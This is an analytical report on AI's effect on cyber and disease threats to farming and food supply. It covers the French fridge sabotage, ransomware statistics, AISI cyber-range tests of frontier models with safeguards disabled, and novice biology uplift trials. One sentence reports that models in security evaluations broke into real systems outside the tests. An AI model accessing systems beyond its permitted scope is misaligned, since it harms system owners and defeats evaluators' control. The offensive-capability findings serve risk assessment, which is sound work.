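Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers scouted their targets weeks ahead. That suggests planning, which makes a student prank less likely, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether Iran or Russia was responsible.

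### Whether the attackers used AI

No investigator has publicly reported that the attackers used AI in either wave. The French statement describes the tools and traces behind the attribution in some detail and does not mention AI. Horne said the French attack was not an AI attack. Eggers said Belgium did not yet know whether the November attack was, but that her agency was worried about AI more generally. She described a huge rise, over about six months, in weaknesses that people had found and exploited using AI.

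Her concern is compatible with Horne's judgement because he was describing one attack and she was describing a trend. But a reader who sees "AI" and "fridge attacks" in the same news story could easily think that investigators had connected them.

Attackers may have used AI even where investigators haven't found evidence of it. A script written by a chatbot would work like any other, and a supermarket's hacked fridge would hold no trace of the conversation. Investigators would usually need the attackers' computers or the chatbot company's records. There is good evidence, however, that the attackers didn't need AI. According to the Centre, Shahid Kaveh had owned software for finding and controlling industrial equipment since at least June 2024, and this ordinary software already automated the repetitive part of the work.

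So the French investigation does not change the previous section's estimate of close to zero uplift. That estimate may not hold for the next attack, because many shops have presumably now changed their passwords and taken their fridge controllers off the open internet. An attacker would have to get past these protections to repeat October's results.

### Counting ransomware

Sabotage on this scale is rare, and most attackers who target food companies want money. A week before the French attack, The Record reported a typical case in Ukraine, where the grocery chain ATB confirmed a cyberattack while the hackers threatened to leak its data.

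The most widely quoted counts come from the Food and Ag-ISAC, the US industry body through which food and farm companies share information on cyber threats. It counted 295 ransomware incidents in the sector in 2025, about 25 a month, and 227 more by July 2026. The 2026 rate is about 32 a month if the count runs to the end of July and about 38 if it stops at the end of June, which is between 32% and 54% higher than in 2025. Part of that rise could disappear by December, because ransomware comes in bursts and one gang that exploits a flaw in a popular product can add many victims in a few weeks.

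Published growth rates for 2025 differ. Some accounts say incidents rose by 23% over 2024, others say 27% or 29%. The gap looks like a disagreement but comes to very few incidents. If all three rates describe the same 295 incidents, the 2024 total would be:

| Published growth in 2025 | Implied incidents in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 23% | 240 |
| 27% | 232 |
| 29% | 229 |

The highest and lowest totals for 2024 differ by eleven incidents, probably because the counts changed between publications. Gangs often name a victim weeks or months after the attack, and some companies disclose attacks late, so a year's total keeps growing after the year ends. Adding late discoveries to the 2024 total lowers the growth rate for 2025, and adding them to the 2025 total raises it. Writers can also keep repeating a rate from an early release after the totals have changed. By all three rates, ransomware attacks on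 food companies grew by about a quarter.

### Whether criminals are singling out food

Food's share of all ransomware has been about 5.5%. A change in that share would be better evidence that criminals have become more interested in food than the rise of a quarter alone.

Food's share of ransomware incidents was 5.5% in 2025, so the 295 food incidents that year imply about 5,360 across all sectors. If the share was also 5.5% in 2024, total incidents rose by the same 23% to 29% as food incidents, and food companies were hit more often because ransomware increased overall.

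If attackers had been singling out food companies, food's share of incidents would have risen. For example, if food had made up 7% of the roughly 5,360 incidents in 2025, there would have been about 375 food incidents, some 80 more than actually occurred. Those extra incidents would need an explanation specific to food, such as gangs learning that companies with perishable stock pay quickly.

The argument depends on food's share of ransomware incidents being steady, and "near 5.5%" leaves room for a meaningful change. If the share had risen from 5.0% to 5.5%, that alone would have raised food incidents by 10%, and ransomware overall would have needed to grow by only about 15% to produce a 27% rise in food incidents. Rounding could easily hide a shift of half a percentage point, as could analysts' decisions about whether a drinks distributor or a fertiliser company belongs to the food sector.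 The figures rule out a dramatic turn towards food, but not a mild one.

A steady food share of ransomware attacks also doesn't show that AI has had no effect. If AI helped every gang attack a quarter more companies of every kind, ransomware attacks would grow by a quarter and food's share would not change. The share is useful for deciding whether food needs a special explanation, but learning whether AI is behind the general rise would require studying how the gangs work.

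The totals are also no test of Daigle and Odd's prediction that cheap AI attacks will bring small farms within criminals' reach. An attack on a thousand-cow dairy counts the same as one on a multinational meatpacker, so a rising total doesn't show whether the additional victims are small farms or large companies.

### What the lists leave out

Kulkarni and co-authors looked at individual attacks in more depth, cataloguing 30 cyber incidents in food and agriculture between 2011 and 2023, or two to three a year. The Food and Ag-ISAC's count for 2025 is more than a hundred times that rate. Attacks have increased, but most of the gap comes from the lists' different purposes. A catalogue of cases needs incidents that someone has publicly described in enough detail to establish what happened, while a running tally can include a company about which almost nothing is known except that a gang has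 named it as a victim.

Thirty cases are too few to give a reliable trend, particularly as newspapers became more interested in ransomware over the same period. The catalogue is more useful as a baseline for judging AI's effect. Because it stops in 2023, nearly all of its attackers must have worked without today's AI models. Criminals could already break into food companies, so a claim that AI has transformed the threat needs evidence of a change from that baseline.

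Both kinds of list miss many attacks. Gangs mostly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so a company that pays promptly may never appear on either. This can also distort the trend, because the count will rise if more victims refuse to pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

Small farms are probably the largest gap in the record of attacks, and they are the victims that matter most to the argument about cheaper attacks. A farmer who loses his herd records to ransomware may wipe the computer and start again without telling anyone.

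Some attacks also look like ordinary breakdowns. People recognised October's sabotage of freezers in French shops because hundreds of shops had the same fault on the same night. If intruders had warmed up the freezers in only one shop, the manager would probably have called a repair company and thrown out the spoiled food. Attacks that spoiled one shop's stock a week might not have appeared in any statistics.

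A ransomware count would also leave out the fridge attacks, since the French authorities describe them as sabotage, not extortion. A broader count could treat October as one incident or as 700. One incident would barely change the yearly total, though it may have cost tens of millions of euros, while 700 would be more than twice the Food and Ag-ISAC's ransomware total for all of 2025.

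## How much AI helps an intruder into farm and food machinery

The intruders who warmed up French supermarket freezers got in through default passwords, so AI would have helped them little. It could help more against better-secured equipment. The best public evidence on this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release.

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks. Its staff give a model a goal, such as taking over the whole network. Without human help, the model has to plan the attack, carry out many steps and recover when one fails.

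### Three simulated networks

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences, and AISI deliberately left a route through the network for models to find. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, and the next best model completed 16.

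The second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology. The third and hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers missed.

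| Range | AISI's report | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None |
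| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |

A model that succeeds in three of ten runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement on The Last Ones between April and May may be partly luck. Luck can't explain the December result. A model that succeeds in all 12 runs very probably has a true rate above three-quarters, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. AISI says the older model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

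The first two views in this debate would disagree about facts only if AI proved good at breaking into well-maintained systems. Zero Energy, one of AISI's test ranges, was meant to be such a system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the models' success as a rapid advance since April. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its ranges. Until then, it was reasonable to expect AI to do little more than carry out known attacks faster.

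GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, Constantin reports. At $168 per attempt, the criminal in the earlier example, who earned an average of $200 from each attempt on a small farm, would make a small profit. Few farm offices are as hard to break into as Zero Energy.

### What the tests made easier

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking. The results therefore measure what the models can do, and a member of the public would get much less help from the released versions.

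A misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the models can break in from outside, and better evidence about what they can do once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

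This flaw matters less for ransomware than it seems to, because gangs often buy their initial access from brokers or get it by tricking an employee, and then do the slower work of moving through the network. Zero Energy tested this second stage.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice the models' attack and respond, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped detection. It is therefore a poor guide to an attack on a large bank, but a better one to an attack on a mid-sized vegetable packer, which may have nobody watching its computers overnight.

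The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that this could make an attack harder or easier, since a small network has fewer ways in but is quicker to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because it believes the models can probably do more than they could show on this range.

### From an office network to a cold store

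None of the three ranges simulated a farm or a food plant. The results apply best to attacks that stop at office computers, where a lot of ransomware does its damage, because a dairy's order and invoice systems are much like any other company's.

There is much less public evidence about attacks on the machinery itself. Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range in April, but AISI warned against reading too much into this, because the model got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range before reaching the industrial ones. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending that network either, and the model started with access to it. So an AI agent can sometimes carry out a simulated industrial attack from start to finish, but ten runs on one range are weak evidence of how often it would succeed at a real plant.

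Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that how difficult a task is for people is an unreliable guide to how difficult it is for AI. Claims that farm equipment is too specialised for AI should therefore be treated with caution.

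During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests. They mostly used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

### Tractors and crop models

Security researchers were finding weaknesses in farm equipment before AI could help them much. In 2022 a researcher known as Sick Codes showed at a conference in Las Vegas that he could take full control of a John Deere tractor's touchscreen console if he had physical access to it. Deere replied that he had taken the hardware apart and that no customer's equipment had been at risk. His work shows that the console had security weaknesses, but not that someone could do the same to many tractors remotely.

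In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a Deere dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that when the machines reached Chechnya, the thieves found that somebody had locked them remotely. The case shows that farm machines can be locked from a distance, at least by people authorized to do it, so owners depend on how well makers and dealers guard that function.

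The AI models that farmers use have weaknesses of a different kind. In 2016, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained an image model to identify crop diseases from photographs of leaves. It was right 99% of the time on pictures like those in its training set, but only 31% of the time on pictures taken under different conditions. Computer scientists have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image model mislabel a picture, and later experiments found the same problem in models that classify plant diseases.

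Models that use data from soil or weather sensors give bad advice when the readings are false. Yuan and Sun describe an irrigation system that went wrong and rotted a crop's roots with no attacker involved.

None of this work shows that criminals can profitably attack crop models. The experiments took place in laboratories, and an attacker would usually have to break in to alter pictures or readings on their way to the model. AI could help with that break-in as it does with any other. For now, a change in the light or a muddy sensor seems much more likely than an attacker to mislead a crop model.

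### More known flaws, less time to repair them

AI may also help intruders without carrying out the intrusion itself. Attackers and defenders both now use it to search software for flaws, and the number they find is growing quickly.

When somebody finds a flaw, the maker normally writes a fix and publishes it along with details of the flaw. Those details make it easier for attackers to work out how to use the flaw, so owners have to install the fix before attackers succeed. AI speeds up both finding flaws and writing working attacks, but it can't make a factory stop its production line any sooner to install an update.

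Food and Ag-ISAC's *State of the Threat* (2026) reports that roughly 48,000 software flaws were disclosed in 2025 and that the total for 2026 is on course for 66,000, about 38% more. Disclosures are running 46.3% ahead of the projection by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw once took days to write, and AI tools can now produce it in hours.

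The same source reports that attackers used only about 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, or around 480. If they use the same share this year, the number will be around 660, an increase that a competent security team could handle by fixing the right flaws first. Food and Ag-ISAC recommends this approach because a food company can't take a processing line offline mid-harvest for every update. However, Food and Ag-ISAC says it doesn't know whether the share will stay at 1%.

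One possible explanation for why so few flaws are exploited is that most are of no use to a criminal, which AI won't change. Another is that writing an attack took skilled work, so attackers concentrated on products that millions of people use and ignored the controller in a grain dryer. If the need for skill was a large part of the reason, attacks will reach more obscure products as AI makes them easier to write, just as Daigle and Odd expect them to reach smaller farms.

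Unsupported equipment is worst off because its owners have no new repairs to install. Suppose people find four serious flaws a year in a supported controller, and its owner installs each repair three months after publication. On average, one known flaw is open at any time (four a year times a quarter of a year). If AI doubles the rate of discovery, two are open, and the owner can get back to one by installing repairs twice as fast.

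If the maker stopped issuing updates five years ago, all twenty flaws found since then are still open. At the new rate, the total grows by eight a year instead of four, and the owner can only replace the controller or keep intruders from reaching it. Many controllers on food processing lines are years old, and Food and Ag-ISAC warns that some may have no fix available.

People who make this argument tend to overlook that a controller reachable from the internet with its default password is already open to anyone, so another flaw makes no practical difference to it. The surge in disclosures matters more for unsupported equipment whose owner has otherwise been careful, for example by changing the password and putting a basic firewall in front of it.

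### What has changed so far

Through most of 2026, the surge in disclosed software flaws did not lead to a matching rise in attacks. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates for months without such a rise. On 3 November, Richard Horne of the NCSC pointed to more than a thousand fixes in one month to Linux, a free operating system that runs much of the internet. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) added that experts had still not seen attackers exploit many more flaws.

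Three weeks later the NCSC's message had changed. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported intruders using AI agents with software that security professionals wrote for authorised testing. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capabilities, but the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed.

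This favours the second view on how intruders get in and the first view on how often they will. The NCSC's tone changed again when AISI published its December results. Peter Haigh discussed those results in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and wrote that the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

Ransomware in the food sector gives a rough check on the earlier months. The Food and Ag-ISAC counted 227 incidents from January through July 2026, 62% more than the 140 in the same months of 2025. Nearly all of this rise happened during 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. The last five months of 2025 had 155 incidents, or 31 a month, and the rate in 2026 has been about the same.

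These counts stop before the NCSC's marked rise began, and weaker models may also have helped gangs in 2025. Still, if AI's sharp improvement in April had made a large difference to food companies by July, it ought to show up in these counts, and it doesn't.

### Who can use the strongest models

One possible reason is that developers have kept the strongest cyber models from most people. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start.

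OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI says both GPT-6.2 models meet this threshold, and AISI's results support this for GPT-6.2 Astra. The company offers a version with fewer refusals only to approved security professionals, and monitors how they use it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it flags as potentially high risk.

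Sources disagree about how much time such limits give defenders. Within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected, citing two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 against three for Mythos Preview. But that comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the Glasswing participants received a much stronger version, which it estimates was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability.

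Open-weight models are harder to restrict because anyone can download and run them without going through a company. They trailed the best closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's report on AISI's tests. One long run on the range cost about $85 with an Anthropic model from the previous generation, $46 with one open model and just over $1 with another. If the gap stays at seven months, open models will match what Mythos Preview did in April by around the end of 2026, and may match the December results by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements cover progress only up to February 2026 and do not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps since then.

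The NCSC said in November that attackers were already using cheap open models or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. Limits on the best models can protect well-defended companies for a while, but they do little for a company whose weaknesses are old and well known, because the models criminals already have are good enough to exploit them.

### What still gets in an intruder's way

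Farm and food equipment varies widely. A single plant may have controllers from six manufacturers, spanning four decades, and wiring that no current employee understands. An intruder who has learned one site therefore knows little about the next. This makes it harder to cause a particular kind of physical damage, because the intruder must know what a controller operates as well as how to get into it.

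AI weakens this protection without removing it. A model can read an obscure manual in seconds and makes customised work easier. But some of the necessary knowledge is not in any manual, and no public test has measured whether a model can work it out from inside the network. Some equipment is also less varied. The French attackers hit about 700 sites in one night because many shops had bought the same few products.

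Physical safety limits are harder to get round. A well-designed boiler has a relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, even if an intruder using AI controls the software. But such limits protect people and machines much better than they protect food. Warming to 10°C doesn't damage a freezer, but it ruins the food inside. The fires at French sites also suggest that some refrigeration equipment lacked adequate limits or that the limits failed.

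Workers can reduce the harm after a break-in by running equipment manually. They can open a valve by hand, and many dairies could milk their cows with the computers off. This helps less as a farm automates more, and it helps almost not at all in a barn designed for milking robots.

Defenders also use AI. Food and Ag-ISAC says it helps stretched security teams sort through alerts and find connected devices missing from their inventories, such as feeders and cold-store thermometers. That doesn't establish whether such tools notice attacks in time. AI can also find weaknesses before intruders do. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a test copy of its own research platform and fixed several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

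Most farms lack engineers like AISI's, who can judge a model's findings and repair the faults. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, also argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In a food plant, for example, an intruder doesn't care if something breaks, but a manager who lets an AI agent change the settings on a running line risks stopping it or spoiling a batch, so he will want a person to approve each change.

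### Where AI makes the most difference

AI helps an intruder least with the most and least exposed equipment. An unskilled intruder can already get into equipment that is on the open internet with a default password, and no model can reach a milk tank that has its own thermostat and no network connection.

AI helps intruders most at moderately defended companies, which have changed their passwords and connected their office and plant networks, but install updates only once a year and have nobody monitoring at night. Breaking into such a company used to take a skilled person days, and gangs had a limited number of skilled people. AISI's tests suggest that a model can now do much of that work for a few hundred dollars, at least once someone has gained initial access. Many mid-sized food processors and distributors are probably in this position, and the most likely result for them is more ransomware.

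The evidence is weakest for deliberate physical damage to well-kept machinery. Three successes in ten attempts on one simulated industrial network, with nobody defending it, are enough to take the possibility seriously but don't show that AI has made it likely. The second view explains nearly everything that has happened to food companies so far, but Zero Energy is a good reason to doubt that it will explain the next few years. A supermarket chain that replaces its old controllers and secures the new ones will shut out the kind of intruder who struck in October, but it will still need someone to notice the kind that AISI tested in December.

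## How much AI adds to the threat of deliberate crop and animal disease

Governments were preparing to attack each other's crops long before AI. In a 2025 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, James Stack, a plant pathologist at Kansas State University, said that many nations, including the United States, once had biological weapons programmes that covered plant diseases. Those programmes date from before 1975, when a treaty banning biological weapons took effect. More than 180 countries have signed it.

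Donachie, a vet at the World Organisation for Animal Health, writes that documented cases of agroterrorism are rare, although crimes involving animals and animal products happen every day (Donachie (2025), in *From Fiction to Reality*). Beck (2026), in *The Rabbit Hole*, a column for the legal news site Court Watch, goes further, saying that no foreign state or terrorist group has ever attacked American farming with disease. The two claims differ partly because of definitions. Donachie counts only attacks on animals meant to intimidate a government or population for a political or social end, so infecting a neighbour's herd out of spite would be a crime but not terrorism.

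Beck reports that American forces raiding an al-Qaeda safehouse in Afghanistan in 2002 found manuals about a possible attack on US agriculture. Stack argues that terrorists have not followed through because they want something immediate and shocking, such as a bomb on a bus. If he is right, they have mostly lacked the desire to attack agriculture, which a chatbot doesn't supply.

Donachie nevertheless calls agroterrorism "not a matter of if but when". The record doesn't justify that much confidence, but it doesn't refute the claim either. If Beck is right, the United States has had no such attack in the 51 years since 1975. A run that long would happen about 60% of the time if the chance of an attack were 1% a year, and about 4% of the time if it were 6%. The yearly risk was therefore probably below 6%, but the record can't show whether it was 1% or close to zero. Almost all of those years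 also came before AI could have helped an attacker.

Natural and accidental outbreaks give a better idea of the stakes. In 2001, foot and mouth disease spread accidentally across more than 2,000 British farms after a farmer broke the rules on feeding pigs and failed to report that his animals were ill. The authorities slaughtered more than six million animals, and the outbreak cost the economy over £8 billion, including lost tourism.

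Stack thinks threat assessments pay too much attention to a single catastrophic organism and too little to the ordinary pests and diseases that keep arriving without anyone planning it. He compares them to a homeowner who protects the house against lightning and fire while termites eat the foundations.

### The claim made to Congress

Grant gave Congress no example to support her claim that AI has made disease attacks on farming easier, and none of the three other officials who submitted statements to the hearing repeated it. Jeff Cooper came closest when he said biological threats were becoming easier to exploit, but he did not mention AI. Suzette Kelly of Customs and Border Protection said threats were evolving and gave examples of smuggling.

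Grant's department may have classified evidence, but published writing on agroterrorism says little about how much AI adds to the threat. According to Beck, Ella Busch and Jacob Ware of Georgetown University argue in a 2026 report that AI, including models without restrictions, may let hostile states and terrorists make more effective biological weapons. Beck's summary mentions no case or experiment to support this. A team of University of Virginia students reviewed the field in the summer of 2026 and called its literature "woefully behind" on AI (National Security Policy Center, *Food Security as National Security*).

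The remaining evidence comes from studies of how much AI helps people with biology in general. The main public studies concern human disease or general laboratory skill, and none tested participants on crop or livestock disease.

### Four times better on a computer, little better in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were answering hard biology questions better than most specialists. For example, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to get results.

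AI can help beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9 times.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of how much AI helps novices. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants how to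 do the tasks, which together imitated the work of producing a virus. The staff who marked the results didn't know who had used AI.

Very few people in either group finished the core of the work.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
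| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. This doesn't prove that AI is no help, though it is sometimes reported that way. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures slightly favoured AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it finished one task about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They made this estimate only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis.

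Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the trials can and cannot show

Laboratory skill depends partly on seeing and doing. Text doesn't seem to convey it well, judging by the gap between Zhang and colleagues' fourfold gain and the modest one in this trial. Beginners also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. In one task, the models often gave incorrect answers, and people who used AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

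The trial is already dated because it used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and found that it beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests. The model also did well on tests in which it carries out a task itself, though SecureBio found those less conclusive. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

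Higher knowledge scores alone would probably not have changed the 2025 trial's result much, because the models already outscored most virologists and the novices still failed. A model that makes fewer mistakes, or detects the user's mistakes, could make a bigger difference. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with late-2026 models. A repeat would be much more informative than another set of exam results.

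The trial also tested only beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with training get more out of AI because they can judge its answers and ask better questions. That matters for the part of Grant's claim about governments. A government can hire plant pathologists, who need AI less for basic knowledge but may use it better. The trial didn't measure which effect is larger.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That is well above the top of the range that Hong and colleagues found. The same pool of forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate in the original trial, so their estimate is a considered guess, and it wasn't about farms.

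### From the laboratory to the farm

Findings about AI and human disease carry over only partly to crops and livestock. Findings about general laboratory skills carry over fairly well, since a beginner who can't handle cells in a dish would have similar trouble whatever the cells came from. It is less certain that findings about knowledge carry over. Plant disease has its own literature and specialists, so a model's score on virology questions doesn't show how well it would answer questions about plant disease. Laboratory trials also can't show what a disease would do in a field.

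People who worry about AI emphasise how much it widens access to knowledge. Stack calls it "a very big deal", although his example, that a person who can't write code can now ask ChatGPT for it, has little to do with plants. He also thinks the same tools can help outbreak responders by setting out their options faster than a literature search would.

People who doubt that AI changes much point to the practical skill and materials an attack needs, and to its uncertain effects. Some of Stack's points support them. He says that starting a crop epidemic is really hard because the environment matters so much and is so variable, and that most organisms that arrive in a new place die out.

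Both sides can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in four would-be attackers learns enough to try, and that one in 100 of those who try succeeds, so that one in 400 succeeds overall. An AI model that taught all of them enough to try would raise the success rate to one in 100. The people who worry would be right to call this fourfold increase large. But 99 in 100 would still fail, and the total number of attacks would depend mainly on how many people wanted to try, which the record suggests is few.

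Teaching attackers would provide no uplift if they already had the knowledge and failed for other reasons. If AI also began to help them overcome those other obstacles, the estimate of one in a hundred would no longer hold. Epoch AI made a related point that AI companies' own biological tests arguably fail to measure the physical obstacles that sceptics stress, and suggested that answering the sceptics would probably take physical trials with people. Hong and colleagues' trial is the largest public one so far, but it tests only skill, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and its contents.

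The public evidence supports a weaker claim than Grant's. AI has very probably made it easier to learn about biology, and it may have made beginners slightly better at laboratory work. Nothing published shows that it has made attacks on crops or herds easier to carry out.

### The Michigan fungus

Claims about farm disease can go beyond the evidence even when AI is not involved. In June 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese scientists, Yunqing Jian and her boyfriend, Zunyong Liu, with smuggling a fungus, *Fusarium graminearum*, into the country. Jian worked at a University of Michigan laboratory, and customs officers had caught Liu with small samples at a Detroit airport in 2024. The fungus causes head blight, a disease of wheat, barley, maize and rice, and produces toxins that can make people and livestock ill.

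Prosecutors in the smuggling case said scientific literature classed the fungus, *Fusarium graminearum*, as "a potential agroterrorism weapon" and called the case a matter of the gravest national security concern (Farm Policy News' *Chinese Nationals Arrested for Smuggling Crop Pathogen Into US*). Plant pathologists were much less alarmed, mainly because the fungus already infects American crops. Harold Kistler, who used to study it for the US Department of Agriculture, said it is extremely common in North America and probably originated there (CBS News' *Fungus in "agroterrorism" arrest already widely prevalent in U.S., researcher says*). The department estimates that the disease it causes costs wheat and barley growers more than $1 billion a year (Food Manufacturing's *What Is Fusarium Graminearum*). Farmers control it with fungicides, and buyers test grain for the toxins it produces and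 reject loads that contain too much.

Kistler had published research with both defendants, so he was not neutral. Roger Innes of Indiana University, who said there was no risk to farmers or anyone else, had examined the evidence for Jian's lawyers. But Stack reached much the same view, though he cautioned that few details were public. He thought a few scientists had most likely disregarded the rules on moving organisms. He did worry that the publicity might give the idea to people who wanted to do harm.

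The defendants did break the law, which serves a purpose even for a common fungus. Purdue Extension's *Why All The Fuss With The Plant Pathogen Fusarium Graminearum?* explains that an import permit lets officials assess the threat and set conditions that prevent the accidental release of dangerous strains. Martin Chilvers, another plant disease specialist, said there are legitimate reasons to bring in such strains, but these two "just didn't go about it the right way" (CBS News' *What is Fusarium graminearum?*).

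Jian pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling and making false statements, and prosecutors dropped the conspiracy charge. They asked for two years in prison, four times the top of the sentencing guidelines range. The judge, who called the case "very strange", sentenced her to the five months she had already served. The prosecutor, Michael Martin, spoke of potential "devastating harm" without elaborating. He told the court he had no evidence that Jian had "evil intent" or that she was working for the good of mankind (Michigan Public's *Chinese scientist pleads guilty in US smuggling case* (2025)).

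The same day, his office's press release described the sentence as a measure against "secret biological threats from China" (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced for Smuggling*). The release mentioned that the Chinese government had funded Jian's research on the fungus and that her devices contained evidence of her loyalty to the Communist Party. Neither fact shows a plan to attack anything. Three months later, at the hearing where Grant testified, both Kelly and Matt Allen of the Department of Agriculture cited the case as an example of the danger to American farming without mentioning that the prosecutor had found no evidence of intent to harm.

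The case is good evidence that people smuggle biological samples and that inspectors sometimes catch them, but weak evidence that anyone was planning agroterrorism.

### Telling an attack from an outbreak

Investigators in the Michigan case had suspects, luggage and a confession, but still could not establish a hostile purpose. An outbreak in a field gives investigators much less evidence. Stack said in 2025 that after 23 years of work, the Department of Agriculture, universities and the FBI had no agreed criteria for declaring an outbreak intentional. He said nobody can be completely certain unless somebody takes credit. Even a claim of responsibility would be doubtful, as the Russian groups' video about the supermarket fridges shows.

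A deliberate outbreak is hard to identify partly because plant diseases and pests arrive all the time in traded goods and packing crates, and hurricanes and dust storms have carried some to the United States. A new disease in a wheat field therefore has several possible innocent explanations. The United States and Cuba accused each other for decades of introducing plant diseases deliberately, and in each case it was very hard to determine who, if anyone, was responsible.

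Another reason is that investigators arrive late, when the first responders may already have destroyed evidence while trying to contain the outbreak. The organism also changes as it spreads, so samples from the end of an epidemic differ genetically from those at the start. Starting sooner helps, which is one reason Stack considers weak surveillance of plant diseases a major failing.

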